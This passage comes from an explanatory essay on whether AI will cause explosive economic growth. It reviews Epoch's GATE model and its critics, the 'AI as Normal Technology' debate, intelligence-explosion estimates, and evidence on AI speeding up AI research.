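Epoch AI also released a review of GATE by the economist Ben Golub, who called it an "impressive achievement" and recommended publication. He praised it for taking human bottlenecks seriously, which he thought many technology leaders failed to do. His main criticism was that GATE holds ρ constant. An AI that does routine work for an experienced employee makes that employee more valuable, but a later version might manage or replace them. Golub suspected that many of GATE's results would be fragile if ρ changed over time or differed across the economy.

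Benzell and Fradkin were harsher in their Empiricrafting discussion. Both put the chance of world growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand, and reading the paper barely changed their estimates. Benzell imagined that AI able to do any non-physical job arrived the next day. If remote work made up a quarter of employment, the AI would have to automate all of that work almost at once for growth to exceed 20%, because nobody could build enough robots by 2027 to do the other jobs.

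Benzell also objected to using the same elasticity of substitution for every pair of tasks, such as trimming a hedge and driving a bus. Most tasks may substitute for one another quite well, but a few that do not can limit total output. An average elasticity would then understate the bottlenecks.

The lack of robots in GATE is a serious gap. Epoch treats software as a perfect substitute for people in every task, including manual ones, and acknowledged at the launch that this is unrealistic. GATE also leaves out regulation that keeps people in certain jobs, and has no separate delay while organisations learn to use AI that is already good enough. These missing factors are close to the bottlenecks Cowen had in mind, so GATE cannot show that those bottlenecks are weak.

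The same is true of his version of the Baumol effect. Potlogea and Ho concluded that Baumol effects are "overrated", but in GATE the effect operates only between tasks that workers do. Households in the model buy a single product, so their spending cannot shift towards slowly improving sectors. The technical paper says that adding different products could strengthen the Baumol effects.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, gave more weight to demand. They agreed that a textbook growth model can easily produce an explosion and expected AI's abilities to keep improving very fast. But they argued that double-digit growth also requires people to keep spending heavily on whatever AI has made cheap, and firms to find buyers for the extra output. They thought growth above 10% extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years and suggested 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline.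 The Cambridge economist Diane Coyle made a similar point in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), writing that few economic studies of AI address what the higher productivity will be for.

Potlogea and Ho replied to the sceptics that GATE leaves out forces that would raise growth as well as forces that would lower it. The first group includes technological progress outside AI and a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software without needing more hardware. They also worried that anyone who keeps adding bottlenecks until the growth rate looks reasonable has decided the answer in advance.

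When Benzell set the date of full automation as late as the online version of Epoch's GATE model allowed, he still got 10% growth in 2030. Potlogea and Ho saw results like this as a sign that the prediction of fast growth is robust. Benzell thought a useful model should at least allow for the possibility of no take-off. His argument is stronger, because a result that appears at every available setting may come from the structure of the model. He and Fradkin still valued GATE as a way for economists and AI researchers to see exactly where they disagree.

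Erdil, the model's lead author, now expects the conditions for explosive growth much sooner than he did in 2025, but still well after 2027. In 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that artificial general intelligence was about three decades away. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. He also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

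### Charles Jones and the last few weak links

Charles Jones, the Stanford growth economist who worked with Tonetti on machine improvement, published the most developed version of the bottleneck argument in 2026. He thinks AI may be the most transformative technology of the modern era, but expects its effect on growth to be modest for a decade or two. Like Clancy, he points out that American growth per head stayed near 2% a year through earlier waves of technology. As Conversable Economist summarises the case, a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but people's productivity has risen far less.

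Jones asks what would happen if AI made all software free. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so the gain would be small. In another illustration, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which he puts at half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%.

With GATE's default elasticity of 0.6, making half of all tasks free in the worked example's formula raises output by 190% if displaced workers stay idle. With an elasticity of 0.2, the gain is 19%, the same as Jones's figure. If those workers found other tasks, output would more than double even at 0.2. Much of the difference between Jones and Epoch may therefore come from their assumptions about how well tasks substitute for one another and what displaced workers do next. The *GATE* paper acknowledges that there is little evidence to settle the first assumption.

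A low elasticity also means that the large gains come towards the end of the process. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concluded that growth speeds up only once AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links. In the journal version, which the Chinese site Huxiu translated in August, he looks 25 to 30 years ahead and says growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. Jones finished the paper before Anthropic approached him about a job, and he began working there on 30 June 2026.

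### Investment and share prices as evidence

GATE's optimal investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, about 24% of world output, compared with the roughly $200 billion the largest AI companies spent in 2024. Potlogea and Ho explained that the optimum is so large because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would capture much of that. Reaching full automation even slightly sooner could therefore justify enormous spending.

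Actual investment has grown a great deal since then but remains far below the planner's spending. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the American data-centre buildout will average about $1.3 trillion a year from 2025 to 2032, and the planner spends more than twice that eight-year total in a single year. Potlogea and Ho added investor uncertainty and research benefits that companies cannot capture, but these frictions do not close the gap, because the optimum was still about 15% of world output.

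They took the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but conceded that investors may see flaws in the model. The second explanation is more convincing, because in March Epoch AI had itself listed the immediate jump in spending among GATE's unrealistic predictions.

Cowen argued that if the same investors expected a very rapid transformation, the prices of many assets would already reflect it. TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen AGI is already here by the original definition* (2025) reports that he applied this argument in July 2025, when Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, was worth $4 trillion but most other companies traded at normal multiples of their earnings. Interest rates offer a similar test. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so if many people believe in explosive growth, rates should rise.

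Prices reflect investors' expectations, which can be wrong. In September 2026, Cowen was challenging people worried about AI risk to name investments that follow from their views. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replied that the advice he had received from such people was mostly optimistic, such as buying Nvidia, and had paid off well. If so, investors had undervalued at least the companies that supply AI. That weakens Cowen's argument a little, although chip makers can boom while everything else changes slowly.

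By then some observers thought share prices assumed faster growth. Elon Musk guessed on 18 September that AI would roughly double American growth to about 4% in 2027. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%* (2026) said this was far above any mainstream forecast, but that investors were already valuing AI companies on the same productivity story. Musk's figure was still far below the 23% world growth that GATE produced for the same year.

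Moll has bet that US GDP per person will not rise by 15% or more in any year through 2033. The economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against such a rise, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). At those odds, betting on 15% growth makes sense only for someone who thinks it is at least 20% likely.

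## "AI as Normal Technology" and the replies to it

Cowen treats slow institutions as one obstacle among several, while Narayanan and Kapoor built a whole theory around them. Their essay, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy over decades. The two computer scientists gave no growth forecast. Their argument was about timing, and they wrote that it would hold however fast AI research went. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people that summer, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that anyone persuaded by the disappointment might have misunderstood the thesis.

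### From invention to diffusion

The essay distinguishes four things that people often confuse. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process by which its use spreads. For a disruptive technology, diffusion may also require firms, laws and habits to change.

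Safety concerns slow the adoption of AI wherever a mistake could seriously hurt someone. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier helped compile about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Their example of a failure is a tool from Epic, a maker of hospital software, for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so the test data contained part of the answer.

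Self-driving cars illustrate the gap between capability (what a system can do at its best) and reliability. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself, because losing a practice game does no harm. Cars improved through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and driving better, but safety limited how much more they could attempt in each round, and the process took over two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expected a milder version of the same problem for AI agents that book travel or deal with customers.

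Organisations also rely on tacit knowledge, which developers can't feed to a model because nobody has written it down. Developers may have to learn it sector by sector, and sometimes company by company.

The longest delay comes from reorganising work. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, and the economic historian Paul David found that electricity then took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics. Many factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but left the rest of the plant unchanged, which saved little. The gains came once they redesigned factories around production lines and found new ways to organise, hire and train workers, largely by trial and error.

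Part of that delay was physical, since a factory laid out for steam was expensive to rebuild. Few offices need rebuilding to use AI, so 40 years is probably too pessimistic an estimate, though the trial and error is harder to avoid.

### Many users, few hours

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence on AI itself was an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI. AI reached that level within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers had reached 20% after three years. But most people used AI so little that it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that a computer was a large purchase, while anyone could try a chatbot cheaply.

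The corresponding gain in labour productivity was 0.125% to 0.875%, assuming each hour of use saves about 15 minutes. A gain at the low end would be too small to see in national statistics, while one at the high end would be close to the entire GDP gain that Acemoglu expected over ten years.

The authors of *AI 2027*, a scenario from the same month in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people, thought this was the wrong way to look at adoption. Their reply, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that the boldest users determine how fast a technology spreads. When a hospital buys a sepsis tool, it needs meetings, a contract, IT staff and training. A doctor who opens ChatGPT needs none of that. They cited surveys from 2024 and 2025:

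| Group | Reported use of AI |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 76% used ChatGPT for clinical decisions |
| Legal professionals | up from 19% to 79% in one year |
| Programmers | 62% already used AI to help write code |
| US government employees | 51% used AI daily or several times a week |

They also objected to measuring adoption by hours of use, because brief use can have large effects. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session.

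This is a good answer to the idea that safety fears will keep AI out of hospitals and law firms for decades, but it is a weaker argument about growth. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan may make fewer mistakes but still sees about as many patients, and GDP mostly reflects the number of patients seen. Bold firms could raise average productivity by taking customers from cautious ones, but that would also take time.

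Software engineering is a useful test because programmers adopted AI agents early. In the July 2026 keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) divided the job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering and maintaining the result. He estimated that writing code was perhaps a third of the work. If AI made that third instantaneous and nothing else changed, engineers would get 1.5 times as much done. He thought the other two parts were, if anything, expanding. Across the whole economy, he said, the process that leads from AI to economic effects "has not really gotten started".

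### Faster learners and faster laboratories

The AI Futures Project also disputed that the real world puts a fixed speed limit on AI. It argued that because teenagers learn to drive in a few months, the two decades that self-driving cars needed mostly reflect how much data those systems required. An AI that learned from fewer examples would need less time on the road. This seems right about driving, but learning from fewer examples wouldn't shorten a drug trial much, because researchers have to wait to see how patients respond.

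The *AI 2027* reply disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about AI companies, which face little regulation, know how to use their own models and have a strong incentive to do so. If AI speeds up AI research, it doesn't matter at first how slowly hospitals and factories adopt it. The reply predicts that the resulting systems will be capable enough to help remove the other bottlenecks, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted a gradual increase in automated research instead of a single moment of take-off. The reply accepts that the increase will be gradual but notes that exponential growth is gradual too.

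Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, tried to work out when such a loop would speed up and when it would fizzle out. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered AI that does all the research on AI software while the stock of chips stays fixed. The core of the argument fits in one equation:

software quality = (accumulated research effort)^r

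If AI supplies the research effort, software that is twice as good does research twice as fast. But ideas get harder to find, and each doubling of quality requires accumulated effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one, so doublings speed up when r is above 1 and slow down when it is below 1.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate r at about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The table shows the simple equation's results across that range, assuming for illustration that the first doubling takes four months.

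| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000 times better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | about 6,000 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 25 months |
| 3.6 | 39% shorter | 10 months |

At Forethought's central estimate, progress accelerates fairly gently, and at the bottom of its range there is no explosion. Davidson and Houlden's fuller model also includes a jump in speed when AI takes over the research, and a limit on how good software can get. They estimated about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one.

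The obvious objection is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a million AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend most of their time waiting. How much this matters depends again on the elasticity of substitution, here between thinking and experiments. Davidson replied that the low elasticities in the economics literature come from ordinary industries and may not apply to AI research. AI researchers could also run smaller experiments, design them better and abandon failures sooner, and more efficient software would let them run more experiments on the same chips. These are plausible reasons to expect computing power to limit progress less, but nobody has measured how much less, and companies usually need to confirm at full scale that an idea works.

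In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then his colleague at Epoch AI, argued that research accounts for a modest share of economic growth, and that AI able to do every part of a researcher's job could already do most other jobs. They still expected very fast growth, but from AI workers spreading through the whole economy rather than from automated research. If they are right, the slow diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor describe matters a great deal, because AI companies can't avoid it by improving their own models.

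### What the two camps agreed on

In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It grew out of a workshop that July where some of them had looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and found none.

The statement uses "strong AGI" for AI that can learn, adapt, cooperate and work on its own at least as well as the best people, at lower cost. Both camps agreed that AI is broadly a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. When AI takes over one task, people move to another, and some other part of the process becomes the bottleneck. Both also agreed that strong AGI within a decade would mean the normal-technology view had failed. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't expect that, because they think building such a system requires long practice in the real world. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median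 dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, somewhat later than their estimates when they published the scenario.

Everyone expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but wouldn't be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight in 2029. They also expected the world in early 2029 to look much as it did in 2025, with people doing most jobs and AI unable to "independently discover new science".

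That last expectation held for about a year. In September 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presented a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, stating that language models could now solve major open problems in many fields. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge announced that he had used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which extends an 1859 conjecture about the function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. The proof includes 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Aaronson (2026) recalled in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that someone had asked him at dinner the night before whether such a proof was still several years away.

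The expectation was wrong for mathematics, by more than two years, but it may still hold for sciences that depend on experiments. A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is new knowledge, even if one could say that mathematics isn't science in the usual sense because it needs no laboratory. One could also question the word "independently", since Alpöge chose the problem, but supervisors often choose problems for their students.

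Both camps made this mistake, but it is more awkward for Narayanan. In his July keynote he said that language models seemed nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" of great human discoveries, apart from a few possible exceptions in narrow domains. The proofs fit another of his claims, though, that AI is much better at work that a computer can check. Some mathematicians are already thinking about what will remain for people when such work takes little effort. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) wants them to decide what should happen to mathematics instead of asking what will.

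### AI research at Anthropic

The joint statement also predicted that automating parts of AI research would speed it up, "but not dramatically so". The best evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on model performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

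*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

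Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate, plausibly because of AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the assessment that the company had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project. Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met the threshold, though it based this on what it expected from future models. By Anthropic's definition, the joint statement's prediction looked doubtful within a year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models could complete some software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. This also counts against the statement's view that AI would not work on its own for long periods before strong AGI.

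It is much less clear whether the acceleration will continue. Cotra calculated that if it compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor's team expect Amdahl's law, computing's version of the bottleneck argument, to limit it. If AI did half of all research work 100 times faster and the other half stayed at the same speed, research would go only 1.98 times faster. To reach four times the old pace, AI would have to take over about three-quarters of the work, and the remaining quarter may be the hardest. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But a doubling with many human researchers still involved and a growing supply of chips is weak evidence about Forethought's r, which describes fully automated research on fixed hardware.

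### Work that a computer can't check

Narayanan and Kapoor think the missing part is judgment, and they have tried to measure it. Two teams with unpublished papers on machine learning gave their research questions to AI agents, which had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer them. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, reported that the agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions themselves. The two teams reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

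AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents dropped their most ambitious goals within a day, left more than half of their budget for using AI models unspent, and answered criticism by adding caveats instead of trying something else. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that two papers is a tiny sample, that the reviewers knew an AI had written them, and that they themselves are well known for expecting this sort of result. They recruited collaborators who disagreed with them. Another limitation is that the agents predate the models used for the autumn's proofs.

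Epoch AI, which has less reason to want AI to fail, found something similar with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. Still, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 82% against that standard. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had reported in October that the leading models of the previous generation averaged 65%.

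An average of 82% can be of very little use to an employer who has to find the faulty 18%. Narayanan made a related point in his keynote. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time may always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, so a firm can hand those tasks over. But if it may fail at any task, someone has to check everything. His team found that reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points over roughly two years in which accuracy rose sharply.

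On 10 November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation and restated their position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take self-improving AI seriously, but they still think human and organisational change will set the pace. They had conceded in the joint statement that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI learned to improve itself.

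They have also become more interested in removing bottlenecks than in pointing them out, and their main example is clinical trials. In July, Narayanan told his audience that a trial often needs thousands of people and takes 10 to 15 years, and that no amount of computing in a lab can change that. In November, he and his colleagues asked whether simulated testing and different regulation could make trials faster.
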